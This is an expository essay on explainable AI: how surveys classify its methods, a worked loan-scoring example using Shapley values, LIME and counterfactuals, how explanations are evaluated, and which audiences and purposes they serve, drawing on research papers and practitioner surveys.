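# Explainable AI: who explanations are for, what they are meant to achieve, and whether checking outputs can replace them

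## What explainable AI is and how surveys classify its methods

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that help people understand how an AI system behaves and why it gives its outputs. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which a training procedure fits a model to examples instead of engineers writing the rules. Such a model can predict well even when its makers cannot explain why it rejected one loan application and approved another. People ask for explanations to justify decisions, to control or improve a system, or to use it to discover something new. Those who ask range from engineers to rejected loan applicants.

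A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings are too complex for them to follow. The usual example is a deep neural network, which passes an input through many layers of simple calculations governed by thousands to billions of numerical weights. The literature often conflates this complexity with secrecy. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list among their motivating cases COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, which its maker kept as a trade secret. Publishing a model would fix opacity caused by secrecy, but seeing every weight of a deep network would hardly help readers understand it. For this reason, Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, objects to using "transparent" as a synonym for "understandable".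 *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) treats the understanding of a black box as a spectrum that depends on a person's background knowledge.

Engineers can avoid the problem by training an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its decisions directly. Guidotti and colleagues found that the literature recognises only a few kinds: decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching tests; if-then rules; and linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add the results. Alternatively, engineers can keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

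Models are classed as interpretable more by convention than by measurement. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) warns that as few as 10 parameters make a model difficult to analyse, while real applications often use hundreds or thousands. Researchers mostly gauge complexity with rough counts, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the depth of a tree. A model can also be interpretable in only one respect. Speith points out that a person may still be able to trace a single case through a decision tree that is too large to understand as a whole.

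Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the aim of explainable AI to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed systems that would reason from statements in a formal language, which people could read and correct. Expert systems followed that pattern, drawing conclusions from rules that specialists had supplied, so they could explain an answer by listing the rules behind it. The earliest work that Vilone and Longo (2020) found in their review of about 350 articles, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, added explanations to a program that helped doctors make diagnoses. Expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s because much of what experts know is hard to write down, and the neural networks that later replaced them had no such rules to list. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004. Interest surged after 2017, when DARPA, the research agency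 of the US Department of Defense, launched an XAI programme of 11 projects to develop models that people could understand without a loss of performance, and explanations designed around the user. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, added a legal motive. By 2022, Speith estimated that the field produced several hundred publications a year, and he knew of six papers from 2021 alone that offered a taxonomy of its methods.

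### One loan application, explained three ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula, with money in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 0 or above:

score = 0.04 × income + 0.3 × years employed − 0.05 × debt − 2

An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 2 years in employment scores 1.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 − 2 = −0.8, and the bank declines. A formula this short is an interpretable model and needs no explanation method, but it is useful for testing such methods because anyone can check their results against it. Suppose an auditor cannot see the formula and can only submit applications and read the scores.

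Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to an output, relative to a point of comparison. Here the comparison is an average applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and 4 years in employment, who scores 0.7. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 2 years in employment scores 1.5 points lower. That difference of −1.5 is the sum of 0.04 × (40 − 50) = −0.4 for the lower income, −0.05 × (20 − 10) = −0.5 for the higher debt, and 0.3 × (2 − 4) = −0.6 for the shorter employment.

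With a linear formula the division is obvious. It stops being obvious once inputs interact, and the standard remedy comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its members. For feature i it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) stands for the score of a mixed applicant, who has the real applicant's values for the features in S and the average applicant's values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in score from switching feature i to its real value, given that the features in S have already switched. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of switching in which exactly the features in S come before i. In short, the Shapley value is the average effect of switching a feature,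 over every order in which one could switch them all.

A small change to the loan model shows what the averaging does. If the bank subtracts a further 0.3 from anyone who has both a debt above 15 and less than 3 years in employment, the applicant's score falls to −1.1. The extra penalty appears when the second of these two features switches. Each feature switches second in half of the orders, so each takes on half the penalty, or 0.15. The attributions become −0.4 for income, −0.65 for debt and −0.75 for years, which again add up to the whole gap. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known family of tools for estimating such values. Exact calculation is mostly impractical because the number of sets doubles with every added feature.

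The analyst has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the explanation. If we use the original formula to compare the same applicant with someone who has an income of 40, a debt of 5 and 3 years in employment, and who scores 0.25, income gets 0, debt −0.75 and years −0.3. Debt is now the main reason, whereas employment was the main reason under the first comparison, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions, and a person who receives only the three numbers cannot tell which question the analyst had in mind.

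A local surrogate model is another way to explain a single decision. The best-known version is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, obtains the black box's output for each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, it picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g departs from the black box f on the altered copies, π sets how quickly their weight falls with distance, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. On the original loan formula, a linear surrogate would recover the weights 0.04, 0.3 and −0.05. Each weight is a slope, the effect of one more unit, whereas the −0.5 for debt above was the effect of a ten-unit difference from somebody else. The two are easy to confuse when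 both are shown as a bar chart of "important features".

The surrogate's weakness is that its slopes depend on the size of the neighbourhood. In the version with the extra penalty, if the copies vary debt only between 18 and 22 and employment only between 1.5 and 2.5 years, every copy incurs the penalty. The penalty then becomes part of the surrogate's constant, and the slopes don't reveal it. With a wider neighbourhood, some copies avoid the penalty, and the slopes for debt and employment are steeper. An analyst can also build a surrogate of the whole model, but this is even harder. In *Annexe 3*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, describes an apparently unavoidable trade-off between making a surrogate simple enough to understand and making it complex enough to represent the original. It recommends measuring the approximation with R², the share of the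 variation in the original's output that the surrogate reproduces.

Guidotti and colleagues define a surrogate's fidelity as its agreement with the black box's outputs, as distinct from accuracy, which is agreement with the truth. Faithfulness is a stricter standard because it measures how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Suppose every heavily indebted applicant in the bank's files also has a short employment record. A surrogate that uses only debt could then reproduce every decision on file, and so have perfect fidelity, while leaving out employment length, which the bank's formula uses.

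A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, without assigning responsibility to any part of the input. The applicant is 0.8 short of approval. Raising income from 40 to 60 would make up the difference, and so would cutting debt from 20 to 4, staying employed for about another two years and eight months, or combining an income of 50 with a debt of 12. Deciding which change is smallest requires a scale for comparing them. Cutting debt by 16 thousand involves less money than raising income by 20 thousand, but which is easier for this applicant depends on circumstances the formula doesn't include. A counterfactual also reveals less about the model than an attribution does. Someone told only that a debt of 4 would have been enough learns nothing about how the bank treats employment.

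### What the surveys sort by

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained taxonomies and found only a few distinctions common across them. One is the stage at which explanation is introduced, which separates interpretable models from post hoc methods. Another is scope, meaning whether an explanation covers a single output (local) or the whole model (global). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the reasons a bank rejected a particular loan as an example of a local explanation, and the key features that govern how galaxies form as an example of a global one. Post hoc methods divide further into model-specific methods, which use the internals of one type of model, and model-agnostic methods, which need only inputs and outputs and so work on any model.

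Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, reviewed more than 200 articles and added a way to classify methods by the form of the explanation, which can be numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. Any of these forms could be used to explain the loan decision. "Debt: −0.5" is a numerical explanation, and the same figure in a bar chart is a visual one. A rule would be "IF income is at most 40 AND debt is at least 20 AND employment is at most 2 years THEN decline", which holds for the original formula because anyone who meets all three conditions scores at most −0.8.

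Beyond these shared terms, the surveys differ mainly because they sort different things. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) draws on 381 papers and sorts methods by technique. It groups the model-agnostic ones into visualisation, knowledge extraction, influence methods and example-based explanation, and separately covers how researchers measure explanations and how people receive them. Guidotti and colleagues start from the problem to be solved. For the bank, their four problems would be to imitate the whole black box with a readable model, to explain one applicant's result, to inspect some aspect of the model's behaviour (say, by plotting the average score against debt), or to train a readable model from the start. Adadi and Berrada criticised this scheme for covering the mechanisms of explanation but ignoring its evaluation. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin and colleagues,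 2018), which is mostly about deep learning, distinguishes methods that imitate a network's processing, methods that explain its internal representations, and networks built to produce their own explanations.

The 2020 review by Vilone and Longo divides articles on explainable AI into reviews, notions of explainability, new methods and evaluations. Schwalbe and Finzel surveyed more than 50 existing surveys to merge their competing vocabularies into a single taxonomy, which they illustrated with about 50 methods. Their taxonomy is the most complete of these schemes, but the need for it shows that the field has not agreed on its categories.

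In the most recent of these works, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier surveys concentrate on explaining a model's predictions. Their taxonomy widens the scope further to include the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the quality of the model and the channel through which an explanation reaches its user. This matters in the loan case because, if the bank had fitted its weights to records from a single prosperous city, no attribution for a single applicant would reveal this, however faithful it was to the formula.

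### One method, several classes

The schemes divide the field by different criteria, so one method can fall into several categories. Speith compared several taxonomies, including those of Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, and Samek and Müller. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which appear alongside the methods from the loan example, are attribution methods for neural networks. A dash means the taxonomy does not include the method.

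| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Explanation by simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Explaining with surrogates |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | – |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example-based explanation | – |
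| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Leveraging structure |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Local perturbations |

Some of these differences are only in vocabulary. "Explanation by simplification" means a surrogate model, so three of the four entries for LIME agree, and the labels for SHAP are synonyms. The fourth entry for LIME reflects a real overlap, because LIME builds a surrogate and then uses it to report feature importance. Counterfactuals are local and can also take the form of examples, such as a similar applicant whom the bank would have approved, so both labels fit. The disagreement in the last two rows is harder to explain. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as a method that perturbs inputs and Integrated Gradients as one that does not, while Samek and Müller do the reverse.

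Surveys also classify some methods oddly in ways the table doesn't show. Adadi and Berrada class surrogate models, including LIME, as visualisation, although a surrogate need not involve a picture. The 2021 review by Vilone and Longo lists SHAP as global and its variant for tree models as local. In the loan example, the Shapley values explained the result for one applicant, so the explanation was local. An analyst can also average their absolute values over thousands of applicants to get a global ranking of features, so "global" describes one use of the method rather than the method itself. Speith sensibly concludes that categories should not exclude one another, and proposes a combined taxonomy in which a method may have several labels within the same dimension.

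### Three levels of evaluation

None of these labels indicates whether an explanation is good. Much of the literature relies on an evaluation scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who complained that researchers were judging interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". Their scheme distinguishes three levels of evaluation by how close each comes to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people who will use them, while they do their actual work. For example, loan officers might review declined applications with and without the attributions, and the researcher would count how many mistaken rejections they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive, because it takes up specialists'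 time.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so that lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output for a given input, or name a change that would turn a rejection into an approval. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher scores explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they mention. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of explanation, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical.

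An explanation can do well at one level of evaluation and badly at another. The three attributions −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6 do very well on brevity, but they are nearly useless to a volunteer who has no further information and must predict what the bank would decide about the next applicant. The volunteer does not know the average applicant's figures and so cannot work out the weights. The surrogate's slopes and constant would let the same volunteer compute the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, so that a claim to help loan officers is tested on loan officers, or at least on people doing similar work. The early literature mostly did not do this. Guidotti and colleagues found that only a few of the papers they reviewed took the user's expertise into account, and that none included real experiments on how long an explanation takes to understand.

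### Choosing an explanation

Classifying methods by technique helps people rule out options. An auditor without access to the bank's weights can rule out model-specific methods, and a bank that has not yet built its system can still choose an interpretable one. Speith also thinks that a taxonomy of how methods work is most useful to someone inventing a method, while a taxonomy of what methods produce is more useful to someone choosing one for an application.

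The three most widely shared distinctions don't separate the Shapley values, the LIME surrogate and the counterfactual for the loan applicant, which are all post hoc, local and model-agnostic. The Shapley values explain why this applicant scored below someone else, the LIME surrogate describes how the model behaves for inputs close to this applicant's, and the counterfactual shows what would have led to approval. An applicant who wants to know what to do next gets that from the counterfactual but has to work it out from the other two. Classifying the methods by form of output separates them a little better. According to Vilone and Longo's 2021 review, many people find numbers dull and hard to understand, developers want explanations that accurately reflect a model's logic, and the lay public prefers a story about which inputs counted most. But an attribution and a counterfactual can both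 be written as one plain sentence, so the choice of form affects presentation without determining content.

The more promising schemes begin with what the person wants to do. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) groups methods by the interventions they serve and judges each method by how effective those interventions are. Speith suggests a decision tree of questions for choosing a method, in which the same method can appear at the end of several branches. Paterakis and colleagues provide a bank of 112 questions that could serve a similar purpose, covering the needs of domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. They stress that decision-makers want to know, among other things, how a prediction would change under a feasible intervention. For the loan model, that question calls for a counterfactual. Requiring the intervention to be feasible also rules out an answer that no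 technical category would exclude, namely that the applicant should already have been in employment for two years and eight months longer.

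## Who an explanation is for and what it is meant to achieve

The rejected applicant, the loan officer who delivers the decision and the engineer who maintains the bank's formula may all ask why the score was −0.8, but each would use the answer differently. Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* lists four reasons people want explanations: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. Later writers often start from this list.

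### Four purposes and their relatives

Explaining to justify means giving the reasons for a particular outcome, especially an unexpected one. Adadi and Berrada distinguish this from describing how a system reasons in general, and they include in it both defending a decision as fair and giving explanations that the law may require. Explaining to control means understanding a system's behaviour well enough to find unknown weaknesses and to correct errors quickly while little is at stake. Explaining to improve rests on the idea that someone who knows why a system produced an output will also know how to make the system better. Explaining to discover means learning something from the model that people did not already know. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go far better than people do and whose strategies human players would like to learn.

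Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) had given a very similar list a year earlier in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They argued for explanations as a way to verify a system, improve it, learn from it and comply with legislation. Improvement and learning are almost the same in Adadi and Berrada's list, but the legal purpose is broader there. Samek, Wiegand and Müller were thinking of who is responsible when a system errs, and of a rejected borrower who wants to know why, whereas Adadi and Berrada include any demand for reasons.

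Others have shortened or extended the list. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, has three purposes because it treats control as part of improvement. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, by Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), adds a fifth, which is getting people to accept and adopt a system. A 2020 draft on principles for explainable AI from NIST, the US standards agency, also listed five types of explanation, but sorted them mainly by who benefits: the user, society at large, regulators, the system's developers or its owner. That list has no entry for discovery.

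| Adadi and Berrada | Samek, Wiegand and Müller | Molnar | Martens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify | Comply with legislation | Justify the model and its predictions | Justify individual decisions |
| Control | Verify the system | (part of improvement) | Reveal erroneous reasoning so that people can correct it |
| Improve | Improve the system | Improve the model | Improve models and the training behind them |
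| Discover | Learn from the system | Discover insights | Long-term learning by everyone involved |
| – | – | – | Increase acceptance and adoption |

Acceptance doesn't fit well with the other goals, since an explanation can achieve it without being true. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, imagine a faulty self-driving car that stops whenever it rains, and a second model that explains what the car does. If the second model is trained on passengers' reactions, it may attribute a stop to a red light, because passengers expect cars to stop at red lights. That explanation would satisfy the passengers, but an engineer who used it to find the fault would look in the wrong place.

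### Whether the four are distinct

Adadi and Berrada concede that the purposes they list overlap, especially control and improvement. Samek, Wiegand and Müller illustrate both verification and improvement with the same case. A model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, but this was because hospitals had treated them more intensively. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), Preece and colleagues describe developers as wanting explanations for quality assurance, which covers testing, debugging and making an application more robust. A developer has little reason to ask whether a given plot serves control or improvement.

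Control and improvement differ in how an explanation is used. For Martens and colleagues, erroneous reasoning is corrected while a system is in use, whereas improvement is made to the model and its training. Suppose the bank's analyst plots score against debt for the loan formula with the extra penalty and sees a sudden drop at a debt of 15. The bank could immediately start sending applicants near that line to a human reviewer, which would be control, or it could refit the formula without the jump, which would be improvement. The same explanation prompts both responses, but they can succeed or fail separately. The reviewers might catch every doubtful refusal while the formula gets no better, and the refitted formula might predict worse than the old one.

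Justification and discovery need different facts. Martens and colleagues distinguish between asking why the system denied someone credit and asking why that person is not creditworthy. The first question is about the formula, so the −0.5 for debt is part of a true answer. The second is about the applicant's finances, and the formula helps answer it only if debt causes people to default, rather than just being correlated with something else that does. Martens and colleagues say that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble telling the two questions apart.

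Justification also covers two separate tasks, justifying a single outcome and justifying the use of a model at all. Adadi and Berrada define it as the first, but a company that wants approval for a medical device, one of Molnar's examples, has to do the second. Fully explaining why the applicant scored −0.8, for instance, would not settle whether the bank should score people by formula. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* gives the second task its own category, role-explanations, which place a model in its social context. Its other categories are diagnostic-explanations, which expose a model's inner mechanisms, explication-explanations, which make an output understandable, and expectation-explanations, which support stable generalisations about the model.

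One explanation can serve several of the four purposes, so they don't sort explanations well. They are more useful for defining success. An explanation meant for control succeeds if somebody stops a bad output, and one meant for improvement succeeds if it leads to a better model. One meant for discovery succeeds if it leads to a claim that holds up when researchers test it on new data. Success is hardest to define for justification, because the word suggests that the decision was right. Zerilli (2022, *Philosophy of Science*) describes the aim as letting interested parties assess whether an automated decision is justified. By that definition, an explanation that shows a decision was unjustified also succeeds.

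### Who is asking

Arrieta and colleagues define an AI as explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for that audience. The same model can therefore be explainable to its engineers but not to the bank's customers. The definition doesn't require the reasons to be true, so the red-light story would satisfy it. Gomes and colleagues adopt the definition but add truthfulness as a separate requirement to address this gap.

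They then consider four audiences for a model that finds tumours in X-rays. The engineer gets heat maps of where the network is focusing after each layer. The oncologist gets a sentence about clumps of cells that look lighter than their surroundings, which suggests denser tissue. Lawmakers, ethicists and insurers need an accurate assessment of risk. The patient gets a set of X-rays with the model's labels next to those of human experts, to show that they agree. That comparison is evidence about the model's outputs and doesn't explain how the model works. If it is enough for the patient, checking outputs has already replaced explanation for this audience.

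Tomsett and colleagues, in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), define audiences by their role in relation to a system, regardless of profession. Creators build the system, operators interact with it directly, and executors make decisions informed by its output. Decision subjects are affected by those decisions, data subjects are people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), applies the scheme to a bank that assesses loan risk. Its employees are operators, executors or both, the applicant is the decision subject, and earlier borrowers whose repayment records were used to train the model are data subjects. Zednik adds that people who use a system or are affected by its decisions mostly ask what it does and why, while its creators also need to know how it does this and where in the system it happens.

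One person can have several roles. A loan applicant who repaid an earlier loan at the same bank is both a decision subject and a data subject, and has an interest in the decision on the new loan and in what the bank did with the old records.

Suresh and colleagues objected in 2021 that roles are too coarse, because people in the same role know and want different things. They prefer to describe a person by kinds of knowledge (formal, practical or personal) and by what that knowledge is about (machine learning, the field the data come from or the wider setting). They describe the person's goals separately, down to the task at hand. The objection is sound, since one rejected applicant may be a statistician and another may never have seen a bar chart of attributions. Gomes and colleagues also point out that a patient can be a doctor, who may want the expert's explanation. But a bank's files show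 who has applied for a loan without showing what each applicant understands about statistics, so in practice the bank will have to start from roles and let people ask for more.

In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) distinguish "inside" explanations, for developers and experts, from "outside" explanations, for everyone else. They reviewed methods for deep networks and found that almost all produced inside explanations. Someone refused a loan would ask why, and what would have changed the decision. Methods that trace an output back to its inputs could partly answer the first question but not the second. Counterfactual explanations can now largely answer the second. They help less with another of the paper's examples, a crash involving a self-driving car, where the police, the insurers and the injured want to know who is accountable. Gilpin, Testart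 and colleagues accept that even a good outside explanation may not answer that question.

### The loan model, audience by audience

Almost every combination of these roles and the four purposes calls for a different explanation. A dash in the table marks a purpose that the audience normally cannot pursue.

| Audience | Justify | Control | Improve | Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (creators) | Evidence for each weight, so that they can defend the formula to managers | Plots of the score against each input, to find jumps and implausible slopes | Attributions averaged over the borrowers whom the formula misjudged | The weights, as hypotheses about default to test on new data |
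| Loan officer (operator and executor) | Attributions relative to a typical approved applicant, to pass on to the customer | Attributions next to the applicant's documents, to catch a mistyped income | Cases where the attributions clash with experience, to report to the developers | – |
| Applicant (decision subject) | The main reasons for the refusal, with a feasible counterfactual | The values the bank used, with a way to correct them | – | – |
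| Earlier borrowers (data subjects) | A statement of which records the bank used and for what | Their own records, with a way to correct them | – | – |
| Regulator (examiner) | The formula, or a surrogate of the whole model with its R² | Counterfactuals that change only the applicant's sex | – | – |

The applicant and the earlier borrowers could find a flaw in the formula but could not refit it, so even a clear explanation would not help them improve the model. The last column is nearly empty because only the developers have the data to check whether a pattern in the formula also holds in the world.

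Feature attribution fits several cells, but the right point of comparison differs between them. The officer's customer wants to know what separates a refusal from an approval, so the comparison should be with someone whom the bank approved. The developers are looking for errors across all borrowers, so a comparison with an average applicant suits them better. As the loan example showed, changing the comparison can make debt the main reason instead of employment, so software with a fixed default comparison will serve some audiences better than others.

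Some audiences want information that others would rather withhold. Martens and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant needs to know this, but it also reveals the bank's threshold. In a worse example, a bank tells an applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a much smaller loan would have brought approval, but leaves out that being male would have been enough. The explanation is true but incomplete, and the applicant might well accept it. The applicant and the regulator both need the missing fact, which the bank has a motive to hide from them.

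### Explanations for people and explanations for questioning models

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, propose a simpler division into two cultures of research. BLUE explanations are for people such as bank customers and patients. They serve responsibility, law, trust and ethics, mostly once the model is in use, and should be simple. RED explanations are for specialists who research data, explore models and debug them, mostly during training. They should be faithful to the model and lead to action, and can be as complicated as the specialist can handle. The colours allude to computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

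Biecek and Samek think the field has neglected the RED side. They base this on reading highly cited reviews from 2023, most of which focus on trust, fairness and non-technical readers. That is an informal sample, but Zerilli also says that most research effort goes into justification, while control and improvement get less attention.

In terms of the four purposes, justification is BLUE and the other three are RED. The loan officer doesn't fit this division, because an officer is not a model developer and needs a simple explanation, but needs it to question the model on a live case. The applicant doesn't fit perfectly either, since Biecek and Samek write that an explanation may help a person either accept a decision or challenge it. They have combined the distinction between specialists and lay readers with the distinction between doubting a model and accepting it. They acknowledge that many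 applications involve both perspectives to some extent. The division is most useful as a warning against judging a debugging tool by the standards of a letter to a customer, or the reverse.

### What researchers and practitioners do

While the literature concentrated on justification, companies mostly used explanations for debugging. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. They found that most explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, not to the people the models affected. The interviews predate the spread of large language models and are best read as a record of practice at that time.

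Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, looked at both research and practice. For research, they used a keyword search and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find 617 papers mainly about explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, but did not assess the quality of the claims.

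By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method. Only 11% formally defined explainability, although about 20% emphasised theory. Faithfulness was tested in 56% of the papers, but only 11% included a study with users. Most papers (76%) claimed a concrete benefit, such as finding bugs or improving a model's performance. Some of those benefits can be confirmed without a user study, but most of the papers that claimed a practical use had not tested it with people.

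The smaller percentages deserve some caution. To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). Even a 12% error rate is as large as the two 11% figures, and with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 30%. The share of papers with user studies ranges only from 9% to 11% across conferences, which is unlikely to be due to chance but could still reflect a consistent mistake. The same procedure found user studies in about 19% of relevant papers at two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that such studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction, which they did not count.

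Biecek and Samek might not regret the low number. They list as a fallacy the belief that every new method needs a user study, and complain that reviewers who insist on one make it hard to publish techniques for developers, whose results end users will never see. But the two papers are closer than this suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues want to know whether explanations improve people's performance on a task, and they exempt research on the insides of models that aims only at scientific understanding. Biecek and Samek ask for a measurable benefit to whoever the explanation is for. On either view, a debugging tool should be tested in a user study with developers, to see whether they find more bugs with it.

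Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people about explanation in practice, and their main results cover the 34 who had used post hoc methods. About 71% of those 34 worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the results reflect researchers more than companies. Respondents could choose several goals for their explanations. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were each chosen by 58.8%, and debugging and improving models by 52.9%. Only three people (8.8%) chose compliance with regulations. Discovery was thus as popular as any other purpose, while few respondents used explanations for legal justification. The questionnaire combined control and improvement into one option, as Molnar would have done. Most respondents (61.8%) were explaining to machine-learning researchers and practitioners, half to experts in other fields, and 29.4% to non-experts.

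Audience and purpose seemed to have little influence on which method respondents chose. They mostly picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Fewer cited rigorous research behind it (29.4%) or a friendly interface for the end user (23.5%). Feature attribution was the most widely used approach (70.6%), but respondents named 16 different techniques. The most common difficulties were not knowing how to check an explanation's quality and struggling to explain the results to end users (44.1% each), while 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work.

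How respondents checked their explanations is more worrying. The most common method, again at 44.1%, was to compare them with expert knowledge. Biecek and Samek point out that when an explanation conflicts with expert knowledge, the explanation may be accurate and the model wrong. The model may be relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in its training data but has no proper connection with the task. An analyst who discards explanations that look wrong to an expert will discard the ones that reveal shortcuts. A further 14.7% had run no check but expected their explanations to be correct because they matched expectations, which has the same drawback.

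Even so, 76.5% reported that explanations had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that data scientists in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The nine respondents who used only interpretable models were more positive, with seven reporting significant help and two moderate help, but a group this small provides only weak evidence.

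Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should have decided what its methods were for before developing them. They want every paper to define what it explains and to whom. When an explanation is meant to lead to action, they also want the paper to specify who may change what. For example, a developer can change a model's training data, but a domain expert who wants to impose a safety constraint may not have the authority to retrain the model.

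They also consider three objections. The first is that many existing methods are so badly broken that researchers should drop them and explore new directions before laying any foundations. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, which new methods would need too. The second is that quick, unrigorous methods can help practitioners now. They answer that firm principles will help more in the long run, but this is a forecast. Their own survey supports the objection to some extent, since three quarters of the respondents got some use out of explanations even though these foundations were missing. The third is that in deep learning, methods came first and theory is still catching up. They reply, more convincingly, that deep learning had benchmarks that showed when a method was better, while explainable AI has no such signal, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

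### One explanation, rewritten for three audiences

One way to serve different audiences is to calculate an explanation once and rewrite it for each of them. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that does this with language models. It starts from a fixed record of one medical prediction and its SHAP values. One model plans a text for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist, a second writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can send it back for revision up to twice. In one stroke case, the checker rejected a text for patients that gave high blood pressure and gender as reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the score.

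Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on models that predict diabetes and stroke. Three other language models served as judges and matched every text to its intended audience. They ranked XstrAI first among 14 systems and variants for clinicians and for patients. For data scientists, they preferred two simpler systems, each using a single prompt that named the audience. The judges largely agreed about what suits patients and data scientists, with agreement of at least 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed much less about clinicians, at 0.34 for diabetes and 0.45 for stroke. Musicco and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the variety of acceptable clinical styles. If they are right, "clinician" would not pick out one kind of reader, which lends some support to Suresh and colleagues.

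The rewriting changed the order of the factors as well as the style. In the texts for patients, factors that a patient can do something about, such as body mass index, moved up by an average of 0.6 places, and factors such as age moved down by 0.3. Musicco and colleagues intended this, and it suits a patient who wants to know what to do, but a patient who reads about weight first may conclude that weight mattered most. The texts also conveyed the direction of each factor's effect less reliably. When a language model extracted the directions from XstrAI's texts for patients, they agreed with the SHAP values about 70% of the time, compared with 99% for the single-prompt systems. Vaguer wording may account for part of the gap.

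Fifteen people also rated XstrAI's texts, five for each audience. When asked whether the explanation had increased their trust in the system, clinicians averaged 4.1 on a five-point scale and the lay readers who stood in for patients averaged 3.0. Nobody rated a rival system's texts, so these scores can't show that the tailoring helped. The questions covered clarity, effort, usefulness and trust, but none required readers to use an explanation, for example to spot a wrong prediction. The diabetes model was 68% accurate, so a clinician who trusted it every time would have been wrong in about one case in three.

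## Explaining to justify a decision

A bank that has refused a loan can answer "why?" in three ways. It can give the causes of the output, such as a debt of 20 thousand that lowered the score by 0.5 compared with an average applicant. It can give reasons that would make the refusal right, such as evidence that people with that much debt often fail to repay. Or it can tell a story that makes the refusal acceptable, such as "We assessed your application carefully against our lending criteria." This may satisfy an applicant, but it fits any refusal.

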